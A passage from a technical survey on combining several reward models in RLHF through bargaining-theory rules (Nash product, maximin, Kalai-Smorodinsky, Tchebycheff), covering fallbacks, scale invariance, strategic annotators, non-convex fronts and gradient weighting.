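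Pooling annotators distorts the scale further. Aouad and colleagues show, for linear rewards and normally distributed comparison data, that standard fitting weights annotators by how variable their choices are, so those who choose most consistently, often because they care most, count least. Their alternative, the sign estimator, scores the reward model only on whether its ranking of each pair matches the annotator's. In simulations it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. Its guarantee requires individual preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average, and the estimator recovers the average utility only up to a positive multiplier.

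These results favor scale invariance. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adds that shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change its optimal policy, so even perfect observation of someone's behavior would not reveal the reward's scale. The paper concludes that aggregation methods should be invariant to such changes.

But changing the assumed noise distribution changes the reward scale nonlinearly, and invariance to rescaling does not cover nonlinear changes. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between two responses is 4.6 times as large when annotators prefer the same one 99% of the time as when they do so 73% of the time. With normally distributed noise, it is 3.8 times as large. Inattention causes another error that rescaling cannot remove. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who partly fall back on defaults,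 such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. The fitted reward includes these defaults, and comparisons alone cannot separate them from considered preferences.

### What scale invariance throws away

Suppose one reward counts dangerous answers avoided, up to 100 in every 10,000 responses, and another measures a mild preference for bullet points, from 0 to 1. The fallback is zero on both, and the Pareto front is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 1). The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both choose (50, 0.5), which allows 50 dangerous answers to gain half the available improvement in formatting. They would choose the same point if the first reward counted misplaced commas avoided. An equal-weight sum avoids all 100 dangerous answers, but only because the safety reward has the larger range in these units. With the same units, maximin avoids fewer than one dangerous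 answer in every 10,000 responses.

The same thing happens with groups. In the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer option 1 by one point and 30% prefer option 2 by ten. If each group's fallback is its worse option and the exponents equal the group sizes, maximizing the Nash product selects option 1 with probability 70%. The minority would still get its option 30% of the time if it preferred that option by a thousand points. Maximizing average utility would always select option 2.

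Designers can make some rewards count more in the Nash product by giving them larger exponents. On a straight front, each reward receives a fraction of its best possible gain equal to its exponent, so an exponent of 0.95 for safety leaves 5 dangerous answers, compared with 50 under equal exponents. Designers must still judge how important each reward is, but retraining a reward model on noisier labels does not silently change that judgment. Choosing exponents for groups is harder, because somebody would have to measure how much each group cares, and Bradley-Terry scores do not separate how much a group cares from how consistently it chooses. Scale invariance is therefore a sensible default when units carry no information, but a poor one when a developer has reliable measurements of harm.

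### Choosing the fallback

The fallback affects the outcome as much as the bargaining rule does. The Pareto front in the earlier example runs from (−3, 5) through (5, 3) to (11, −1), with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. The table applies the three bargaining rules to this front with four different fallbacks. Refusing every request is assumed to score −2 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness.

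| Fallback | Nash product | Maximin | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (3.4, 3.4) | (5.26, 2.83) |
| Refusal (−2, 4) | (−0.5, 4.38) | (−1.4, 4.6) | (−0.5, 4.38) |
| Strict threshold (1, 3) | (3, 3.5) | (1.8, 3.8) | (3, 3.5) |
| Lax threshold (1, −1) | (6, 2.33) | (5, 3) | (6.71, 1.86) |

Using refusal as the fallback leads every rule to a policy less helpful than the reference model, because harmlessness may not drop below 4. If refusing were the most harmless behavior available, no policy could score above the fallback on harmlessness. Every permitted policy would then have a Nash product of zero, so the Nash rule would not rank them. Refusal makes more sense as a fallback only for dangerous prompts, where a developer would prefer no answer to a bad one.

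A fixed threshold lets a developer state directly what is unacceptable. But "harmlessness of at least 3" has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the scores, using anchors or a standard set of responses. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses thresholds as constraints, maximizing one primary objective while keeping the others above tunable lower bounds. In the example, maximizing helpfulness with harmlessness at 3 or more gives (5, 3), whereas the Nash product with a fallback of (1, 3) gives (3, 3.5), because the product also increases with harmlessness above the minimum.

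*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), a paper on multi-objective learning in general, calculates the fallback instead of leaving the designer to choose it. The objectives first compete until training reaches an approximate equilibrium, and the losses at that equilibrium become the disagreement levels. However, the outcome then depends on how the designer sets up the competition. The reference model is still the easiest fallback to measure and justify, but it changes with every new base model.

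### Estimating the ideal point

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs an ideal point, which a developer can estimate by training one extra policy per reward to maximize that reward while keeping the others at or above their fallback values. This training is also the most likely to find responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

The highest scores are the least trustworthy for a statistical reason too. *ResponseRank* notes that Bradley-Terry fitting gives definite scores only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Its final score depends on when training stops and how strongly training penalizes large scores.

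An error in the ideal point can change the trade-off even if the scores of ordinary policies are accurate. Suppose the helpfulness model overrates some strange responses, so that the estimated best score is 15 instead of 8. With the reference model as fallback, the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves from (5.26, 2.83) to (6.30, 2.14), which reduces harmlessness because of helpfulness gains that don't exist. The Nash choice stays at (5, 3) because it doesn't depend on the ideal point. This is a substantial practical advantage that the axioms don't capture.

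### Better base models and filtered responses

When the feasible set expands, individual monotonicity guarantees that the harmlessness score won't fall, but only if the best possible helpfulness score stays the same, and new base models usually raise it. Maximin's stronger guarantee covers any expansion, as long as the fallback stays fixed.

Suppose a new base model leads to the same Pareto front as before, but its reference version already scores 3 on helpfulness instead of 1, so the fallback moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Harmlessness falls from 3 to 2.67 under the Nash product, from 3.4 to 3 under maximin and from 2.83 to 2.43 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, even though the front has not changed. The Nash product is now calculated from helpfulness gains above 3 instead of 1, so a further gain in helpfulness raises it by a larger proportion. The other two rules also shift toward helpfulness.

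If a small loss of harmlessness comes to allow a much larger gain in helpfulness than before, a designer may reasonably accept a slightly lower harmlessness score. But a developer who has promised that no release will be less safe than the last cannot rely on any of these monotonicity axioms. Requiring each release to score at least as high on harmlessness as the previous one would keep the promise directly.

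Independence of irrelevant alternatives raises a similar practical issue, because developers may filter out responses before training. Removing only policies that a rule would not have chosen can change the result under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but not under the Nash product or maximin. Kalai and Smorodinsky argue that a party may point to what it gave up, which makes sense when the party is a group of users. It is hard to justify favoring brevity to make up for extremely short answers that nobody would have released, so independence seems the better axiom for a designer's own objectives.

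Even the Nash product keeps this property only if the scores stay fixed, and filtering can change them. Halpern and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry fitting is sensitive to near-duplicate responses, which language models often produce. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so A ranks higher, and then a near-copy of B is added that everyone ranks just below B. Under the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4, so B overtakes A. Deleting the copy puts A back ahead, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed.

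### Duplicate reward models

A developer might train two helpfulness models on similar data, or run several safety classifiers that detect nearly the same thing. The symmetry axiom requires equal treatment of reward models, not of the qualities they measure, so a quality measured by two models can count twice.

On the curved front from the previous section, with both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the equal-weight sum chooses (0.5, 0.75). Adding an exact copy of reward 2 moves that choice to (0.25, 0.94). The copy also moves the Nash product's choice from (0.58, 0.67) to (0.45, 0.80). Reward 2's gain now enters the product twice, which has the same effect as exponents of ⅓ and ⅔. The choices of maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule do not change, because duplicating a reward does not change the smallest value.

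That immunity covers only exact copies. If two models measure the same quality with independent errors, the smaller of their two scores for a response tends to be too low, by an average of 0.56 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed. Per-response maximin therefore tends to score responses lower on any quality that several noisy models measure. Averaging each model's scores over many responses before taking the minimum removes most of this effect.

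Maximin ignores duplicate reward models, which can be a fault when the models represent groups of people, because a group that doubles in size arguably deserves more influence. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss false-name-proofness, which requires that nobody can benefit by taking part under several accounts. If each account has its own reward model, people can benefit this way under the sum and the Nash product. Splitting one exponent among duplicate models or accounts would solve the problem for the Nash product, but someone must first identify the duplicates.

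### Annotators who misreport

Misreporting is a concern when reward models represent groups of annotators rather than qualities such as helpfulness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who answer comparisons strategically to obtain a policy they like. In one example, two features describe each response, with values (½, ½) for response a and (¾, 0) for response b. Labeler 1 values only the first feature and labeler 2 only the second. The total value is 1 for a and ¾ for b, so maximizing the sum selects a, and labeler 1 gets ½. Labeler 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as it likes the first. This reduces labeler 1's reported value for a to 0 and the reported total for a to ½. The total for b is still ¾, so b is selected and labeler 1 gets ¾.

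Maximin is vulnerable to the same lie. If labeler 2 values each feature at ½ and both labelers report honestly, maximin picks a, which gives each labeler ½. The false report makes a appear worthless to labeler 1, so maximin picks b and labeler 1 again gets ¾.

Labelers can also gain by lying under the other two rules. In the first example, if the fallback is zero for both labelers and the policy can mix the two responses, lying raises labeler 1's true payoff from 0.50 to 0.625 under the Nash product, and from 0.56 to 0.625 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Scale invariance blocks the crudest manipulation, in which a labeler multiplies all their preferences by ten, but it doesn't block lies about which features a labeler likes.

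Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler exaggerates a preference for a feature that nobody cares about, and maximizing the sum then selects a policy with almost no value to anyone. They also prove that, with k labelers, any method under which honesty is always a labeler's best strategy achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof turns such a method into a voting rule. A classical voting theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite then leaves only rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, along with random mixtures of these.

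A median can be less sensitive than an average to one rater's false report. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median remains 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature and choosing a policy that does well under cautious estimates of that median. The possible benefit from lying shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons. The guarantee assumes linear rewards and a policy that can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption is strong for text, where longer answers also tend to be more detailed.

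### Rankings instead of scores

If the units of reward mean so little, one could go further and keep only the order in which people rank responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) does this for the step before the four rules, where many annotators' rankings are combined into one reward model. The paper requires the reward to be a linear function of a response's features and tests two axioms. Pareto optimality, applied here to rankings, requires that A get a higher reward than B if every annotator prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is achievable.

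Bradley-Terry fitting fails both axioms, as does fitting with a broad class of other convex losses. The unanimity failure is surprising because, when every response can have its own score, Bradley-Terry fitting reproduces the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. The failure comes from making all responses share a few parameters.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the mechanism with a single annotator and a reward whose weight vector must have length one. Three responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01), and the annotator's own weights are (0.5, 1), which rank a first, c second and b last. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c involve large differences in features, so they dominate the loss and push the fitted weights close to (1, 0). Those weights rank b above c, contradicting the only annotator.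 Disagreement among several annotators limits the size of the weights in a similar way, even without an explicit constraint.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A pooled reward model can then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. They prove that this can still happen with richer models, whether polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Linear rewards do respect unanimity if the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in feature space evenly. Majority consistency still fails, but they doubt that it is desirable, because it can let a side with just over 50% decide the whole outcome.

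This is a good argument for keeping reward models separate until aggregation. If response A scores higher than response B on every reward, any weighted sum with positive weights also ranks A above B. But the single-annotator example shows that one model can misrank responses even when no objectives conflict, so keeping the models separate doesn't prevent every error.

Ge and colleagues satisfy both axioms by building the ranking one position at a time. Their rule considers responses in order of how many majority contests they win, and places a response only if a linear reward can put it there without overruling a unanimous preference. This works only if some linear reward respects every unanimous preference, which they ensure by assuming that each annotator's ranking is itself linear. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that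 assumption. They let each response's score deviate from the linear formula and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, they remove enough of those preferences to break it.

Individual corrections don't help with unseen responses, so Nasipuri and colleagues deploy only the linear part and train it to make few errors without them. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a deliberation project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. The best version reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for linear Bradley-Terry fitting. For unanimous preferences alone, the error rates were 0.44% and 2.24%. These results show that a linear reward can nearly satisfy the axioms on the rankings used to fit it, but they don't measure how well it would rank new responses.

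Alamdari and colleagues rank whole policies, so their method is a direct alternative to the four rules. A policy's rank for one party is the share of all possible policies that are no better for that party. Their max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank across the parties is highest, which is maximin applied to ranks. They prove that some policy always has a rank of at least about 37% for every party.

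Their experiments simulated agents who shared one inspector for five warehouses and attached penalties of different sizes to incidents. With one agent per warehouse, inequality on the Gini index, where zero means perfect equality, was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for maximin and 0.02 for max-quantile. The sum nearly ignored one agent. But these figures use payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for every agent, which assumes that differences in scale don't matter. If an agent with larger penalties suffers more, favoring that agent may be right. The experiments also left out rules that maximize the product of gains or equalize fractions of the best gain, which are also scale-invariant.

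Applying this method to language models would be difficult. Finding the policy that is optimal for the largest number of parties is computationally hard even to approximate, and so are some related voting rules, although integer programming works on small problems. Ranks also depend on which policies are being compared. Almost every distribution over strings of text produces gibberish, so any fluent model would outscore nearly all of them on every reward, and a cautious assistant and a reckless one would rank almost the same. A developer could instead rank a smaller set of trained models, but then adding more models of one kind would change the result.

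## Trade-offs that are not convex

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. The fallback is 0 on both rewards. With weights w and 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so no weighting selects C.

All three bargaining rules select C when applied to individual responses. C's smallest gain is 0.4 and its product of gains is 0.16, while both values are 0 for A and B. Each reward's best possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same result as maximin.

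Neither A nor B dominates C, so C is on the Pareto front of the three responses. The sum misses C because C lies below the straight line from A to B. A set is convex if it contains the line between any two of its points, so a set of three separate points is not convex. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a front. If the whole front curves inward, the sum finds only the two ends.

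### Mixing policies fills the gap

A policy that gives A and B half the time each has average scores of (0.5, 0.5). It beats C on both rewards, so every rule ranks it above C at the policy level, although no user sees a balanced answer.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same example to argue against scoring averages, on the grounds that a policy should not be called fair if it is unfair every time it runs. By Jensen's inequality, the earlier point that per-response scoring is the stricter standard under maximin also holds for every concave measure of welfare, including the geometric mean of the gains.

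Mixing fills the gaps in any set of responses. Take two policies π and π′ and a number λ between 0 and 1, and let the mixed policy give response y to prompt x with probability

λ · π(y|x) + (1 − λ) · π′(y|x)

An expected score is a sum of scores multiplied by probabilities. The mixed policy's expected score on reward i is therefore

λ · uᵢ(π) + (1 − λ) · uᵢ(π′)

The same λ applies to every reward, so as λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixed policy's vector of expected scores covers the line segment between the vectors of the two original policies. The expected scores of all stochastic policies therefore form a convex set, whatever the reward models measure.

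The proof treats a response as a single choice. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to decisions made over many steps, which would include a conversation with several turns. It proves that if there are finitely many situations and actions, the expected scores form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners.

A mixed policy's KL divergence from the reference model is never more than the weighted average of the two policies' divergences. So when the KL penalty is subtracted from every score, the mixed policy still does at least as well as the corresponding point on the line between the two policies' scores.

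### The weights that each rule implies

At policy level, convexity ties the Nash product closely to the weighted sum. Let g₁*, …, gₙ* be the gains of the policy with the largest product, and g₁, …, gₙ those of any other policy. Mixing in a small share t of the other policy changes each gain by t(gᵢ − gᵢ*). The logarithm of the product then changes by approximately

t · [(g₁ − g₁*)/g₁* + … + (gₙ − gₙ*)/gₙ*]

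This change cannot be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. It follows that

g₁/g₁* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n

The Nash policy reaches n, so it also maximizes a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is 1 divided by its gain. The Nash rule determines the weights, but maximizing a weighted sum could also produce any policy it selects.

In the earlier example, the compromise policy had the largest Nash product, with gains of 4 in helpfulness and 2 in harmlessness. The implied weights are ¼ and ½, so harmlessness counts twice as much as helpfulness. With weights of 1 and 2, the compromise policy has a weighted total of 11, compared with 9 for the policy trained on helpfulness alone, 7 for the one trained on harmlessness alone and 3 for the reference model.

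A similar result holds for maximin. The smallest gain equals the lowest possible weighted average of the gains, which puts all the weight on the smallest one. Maximin can therefore be treated as a game between one player who picks a policy to raise the weighted average and another who picks the weights to lower it. When the set of achievable gains is convex, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium. The first player's equilibrium policy is the maximin policy, and it also maximizes the weighted sum under the second player's equilibrium weights. The same argument covers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule once each gain is divided by its best possible value.

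On the original scale of the curved front from the second section, the Nash product implicitly gives reward 2 a weight 3.5 times that of reward 1. The ratio is 3.2 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and 8.5 for maximin. A developer who happened to try these weights would get the same results without bargaining theory.

Bargaining rules add a way to set and adjust the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves to someone's judgment. They derive the weights from the fallback and the feasible set. When a better base model moved the fallback from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the Nash choice moved from (5, 3) to (5.5, 2.67), and the implied weight on harmlessness fell from 2 to 1.5 times the weight on helpfulness. Fixed weights of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness would have left the choice at (5, 3).

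Weights also don't determine a single policy when the front has a straight section. Every mixture of A and B has the same total under equal weights, so training on the sum could end at any of them, including a policy that always gives A. Unequal weights lead to one end or the other. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weighted sum gives a designer little control in such cases. Maximin's choice in the helpfulness example, (3.4, 3.4), has this problem because the weights that make it optimal also make every other point on the line between (−3, 5) and (5, 3) optimal.

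The KL penalty removes these ties, because each weighted sum then has exactly one optimal policy. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, both weights are ½ and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. C appears only because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

### Where the gaps remain

The proof of convexity assumes that every policy is available, but a network with limited parameters may not be able to represent the mixtures. For example, a very simple model might write two sentences, each independently helpful with probability p and cautious otherwise. Two helpful sentences score (1, 0), two cautious ones score (0, 1), and one of each makes a contradictory answer that scores (0, 0). The expected scores are p² and (1 − p)², so p = ½ gives only (0.25, 0.25), while an even mixture of p = 0 and p = 1 would give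 (0.5, 0.5).

Every weighted sum of these scores is largest at p = 0 or p = 1, but maximin and the Nash product both give p = ½. The implied weights at p = ½ are equal, but the equal-weight sum is lowest there, so training on that sum would push the model away from the Nash policy. A real language model can reach (0.5, 0.5) by making its second sentence depend on its first, but it may have subtler limits of the same kind.

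Training can also stop before it reaches the Pareto front. Chen and colleagues explain that gradient methods generally converge to a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted combination of the objectives' gradients is zero. Every Pareto optimal policy meets this condition, but so do some worse ones. A developer who picks from a handful of finished models also has only separate points to choose from. Randomly serving one of two models would fill the gap between them, but the developer would have to run both, and users would get inconsistent answers.

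Decoding also matters, because a system that always gives the most probable response turns a policy with 51% A and 49% B into one that always gives A. Qiu and colleagues show that when policies cannot be random, some Pareto optimal policies are not optimal for any weights. Averaging over prompts partly avoids this limit. With 100 prompts like the one in the example, a deterministic policy can answer 50 with A and 50 with B, and the average is again (0.5, 0.5). But it would have to treat similar prompts differently for no good reason.

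The most important exception is a requirement that each response be balanced. Under per-response maximin, the best policy always gives C. No weighting of the original rewards makes this policy the best one. Always giving C lowers the average on each reward from 0.5 to 0.4, which seems acceptable if A is a dangerous answer and B a useless one.

Balance over a longer period is harder to achieve. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash product in general, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. In their proof, the policy hands out indivisible items one at a time, so the value of each decision depends on who already has what. They give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. What it should buy this week depends on who got their favorite last week. This difficulty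 doesn't arise with the Nash product of expected scores, or when a single response is scored once.

### Minimizing the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarization is a common alternative to the weighted sum for fronts that curve inward. It measures how far each score uᵢ falls short of an ideal value zᵢ, multiplies each shortfall by a weight λᵢ, and minimizes the largest result:

max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)

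In the three-response example, both ideal values are 1. With both weights equal to 1, the largest shortfall is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, so C wins. C keeps winning until one weight is more than 1⅔ times the other.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a special case of minimizing the largest weighted shortfall. Let zᵢ be the ideal point of bargaining theory and set each weight to 1/bᵢ, where bᵢ is the reward's best possible gain. The weighted shortfall is then 1 − gᵢ/bᵢ, so minimizing the largest shortfall is the same as maximizing the smallest fraction gᵢ/bᵢ.

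Tchebycheff methods usually take each reward's unrestricted best score as the ideal, even if reaching it pushes another reward below its fallback. In the helpfulness example, this moves the ideal point from (8, 4) to (11, 5). With weights rescaled to match, the chosen point moves only slightly, from (5.26, 2.83) to (5.38, 2.75). Binois and colleagues describe a similar connection to the reference point method that Andrzej Wierzbicki developed around 1980, in which a decision maker sets an aspiration level and a minimum acceptable level for each objective. The ideal point can serve as the aspiration level, and the nadir point, which combines the worst scores found on the Pareto front, can serve as the minimum.

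Tchebycheff weights also give more control when the Pareto front is a straight line. Qiu and colleagues use the example of two responses that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). A weighted sum with equal weights gives every mixture of the two the same total, and any other weights select one response alone. Under Tchebycheff scalarization, equal weights select the mixture that scores (0.5, 0.5), and weights of ⅓ and ⅔ select (0.4, 0.6). By varying the weights, a designer can reach every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not the set of achievable scores is convex.

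The method has two drawbacks. It guarantees only weak Pareto optimality when several policies tie, so a developer may need a second step to find the best of them. The maximum also has a kink wherever the largest shortfall switches from one reward to another, which makes gradient training slow. Chen and colleagues give a rate at which halving the error takes about four times as many steps. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

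μ · log[exp(λ₁(z₁ − u₁)/μ) + … + exp(λₙ(zₙ − uₙ)/μ)]

which approaches the maximum as μ shrinks. Qiu and colleagues prove that the smooth version is better at separating Pareto optimal policies from weakly optimal ones.

### Tests in small environments

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared these methods on two small grid worlds, using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. In one of them, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine searches for treasure and is penalized for every step, with more valuable treasures farther away. The front curves inward and has ten optimal solutions. Shah and Jeewa trained with 11 different weightings for each scalarization and averaged the results over ten trials. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which stores many trade-offs instead of combining the rewards.

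| Method | Solutions found (of 10) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Tchebycheff | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region between the solutions found and a fixed, poor reference point. It differs little between the methods here because the two extreme solutions already cover most of the region.

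As the theory predicts, the weighted sum found only those two extremes: a treasure score of 1 with a time score of −1, and 18.61 with −8.64. Tchebycheff usually added one solution at (1.96, −4.10). But choosing randomly between the extremes, with odds that give the same average time score, gives an average treasure score of 8.1. The weighted sum therefore missed nothing of value if only averages matter, but it missed eight of the ten options if every trip has to be balanced.

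Tchebycheff's poor result reflects the learning algorithm more than the objective, which can reach all ten solutions in principle. The algorithm applied the formula to estimated future rewards at each step, and Shah and Jeewa note that this is not guaranteed to find a Pareto optimal solution. Both scalarized methods also lost solutions they had found earlier in training.

The ranking reversed in the second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true front is unknown. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Tchebycheff. Although Tchebycheff can in principle reach every point on a front, training with it found fewer solutions, 9 against 12 for the sum in the paper's results table (the text gives 11 and 14).

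Larger tests support the same caution. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a city's resources under changing priorities. Of the scalarizations they tried, smooth Tchebycheff was the most robust on highly non-convex fronts. Their agent reached the full ideal hypervolume on a smooth convex problem. The two hardest problems had broken, non-convex fronts and rewards that stayed at zero until the agent committed enough resources. On these, the best of four methods reached only 28% and 30% of the ideal hypervolume, and results on the first varied widely between runs.

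### Bargaining theory without convexity

The theorems behind the bargaining rules may not hold when a developer must choose a single response or finished model. Suppose the options are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), along with everything worse than one of them. Both have a Nash product of 0.5, the highest available, so the Nash rule no longer gives a single answer.

No other rule can choose a single point from this set without breaking Nash's axioms. The set is symmetric, so a single choice must give both rewards the same gain, and the best equal point is (0.5, 0.5). That point is not Pareto optimal, because (1, 0.5) improves one reward without reducing the other. Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Proportional Nash solutions*, attribute the general impossibility result to Marco Mariotti. Each extension they survey gives up something different.

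- Mamoru Kaneko, in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem* (1980), accepts every option with the largest product. This gives up a single answer.
- Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, keeps a single answer but gives up equal treatment. The product may then have unequal exponents, and a larger exponent on reward 1 selects (1, 0.5).
- Conley and Wilkie (1996), in *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems*, keep a single answer and equal treatment but give up Pareto optimality. They find the Nash choice as if mixtures were available, here (0.75, 0.75), and move back towards the fallback until they reach a feasible point, (0.5, 0.5).

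*Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) separates two ideas that Nash's symmetry axiom combines. Anonymity means that if (1, 0.5) is acceptable in a symmetric problem, so is (0.5, 1). Equality means that only equal gains are acceptable in such a problem. The two coincide when the set is convex and the solution selects a single point. Kaneko's version of the Nash solution satisfies anonymity but not equality.

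Exact ties are unlikely with real reward models, but near ties cause a practical problem. If the two products are 0.50 and 0.51, a small scoring error can switch the choice to a very different response. On a convex set, a small change in the options moves the Nash choice only slightly.

In 2011, Xu and Yoshihara proposed using the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea to break ties in the product of scores. For example, among the options (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0.5, 3), the first two tie with a product of 4. The best scores among all three options are 4 and 3. As fractions of these, the lowest scores of the tied options are ⅓ and ½, so (2, 2) wins. A second version takes the best scores only from the tied options. These are 4 and 2, so both lowest fractions are ½ and the tie remains. The first version violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because its result depends on (0.5, 3), an option it doesn't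 choose.

A designer may instead want to keep several options open. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) criticizes the usual independence axiom for rules that can select more than one option. Suppose a designer regards (4, 1) and (2, 2) as equally defensible, and then (2.1, 2.1) becomes available. The designer might naturally keep (4, 1) and replace (2, 2) with the new option. The usual axiom forbids this because it requires a rule that keeps either of the old choices to keep both.

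Weaker axioms permit rules that discard an option only when another is clearly better. One such rule discards an option only if another beats it under every exponent in a range. With exponents on reward 1 between ⅓ and ⅔, (4, 1) beats (2.1, 2.1) when the exponent is above about 0.54 and loses below that, so the rule keeps both. This suits a developer who can say only roughly how much each reward matters.

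Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule work better without convexity. *The bargaining problem without convexity* (Conley and Wilkie, 1991) replaces convexity with the assumption that any option can be made worse on one reward without affecting the others. Kalai's theorem for maximin still holds, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem if it requires only weak Pareto optimality. Under this weaker requirement, both rules choose (0.5, 0.5) when the options are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), even though either option would raise one reward without lowering the other. A finite list of responses may contain no option with exactly equal gains or fractions, so a developer has to maximize the smallest gain or fraction instead.

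Allowing mixtures would resolve the example, since all three bargaining rules would then choose (0.75, 0.75). In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects to rules that change their choice when mixtures are allowed, arguing that an option that is best without randomizing should still be among the best with it. This principle follows from the same expected-utility requirement as in Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler accepts that a public coin toss can have value of its own because people care about having had a chance, but a secret toss lacks this value. Sampling from a language model is closer to a secret toss, because the user doesn't see the other responses that might have appeared.

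Peitler's axiom, combined with scale invariance, Pareto optimality and some weaker conditions, leads to relative utilitarianism. This rule rescales each gain to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. It gives A and B a total of 1 each and C only 0.8, so it never selects C, the balanced response. A designer who wants C has to value balance within each response, which no sum of the separate scores can represent.

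## From rule to training algorithm

Training changes a policy in small steps. Each reward model has a gradient, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises that model's expected score fastest. The gradient's length measures how steeply the score rises in that direction. At each step, the trainer multiplies each gradient by a weight, adds the results and moves the parameters along the sum. The four rules differ in how they set the weights.

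| Rule | Weight on reward i's gradient | Weights when the gains are 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wᵢ, fixed in advance | 1 and 1 (equal weights) |
| Nash product | 1/gᵢ | 10 and 2 |
| Maximin | 1 for the smallest gain, 0 for the rest | 1 and 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/bᵢ for the smallest fraction gᵢ/bᵢ, 0 for the rest | 0 and 0.5 (if the best gains are 0.2 and 2) |

The Nash weights come from maximizing the logarithm of the product of the gains, which the same policy maximizes as the product. The derivative of log gᵢ is 1/gᵢ, so each reward's weight is inversely proportional to its current gain. With gains of 0.1 and 0.5, a further 0.01 raises the first by 10% and the second by only 2%, so the first reward gets five times the weight. Maximin also favors the first reward, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule trains the second, which has reached a quarter of its best gain while the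 first has reached half.

Power means cover the range between these rules. Their weights are proportional to gᵢ^(p−1), so the first reward gets 2.2 times the weight of the second at p = ½, 25 times at p = −1, and about 49 million times at p = −10, which is effectively maximin.

At the policy level, the trainer estimates each gain from a batch of responses, computes the weights, and rewards each response with the weighted sum of its scores. Each training step is therefore an ordinary weighted-sum step with recomputed weights. Per-response aggregation doesn't need these weights because each response's combined score is already its reward.

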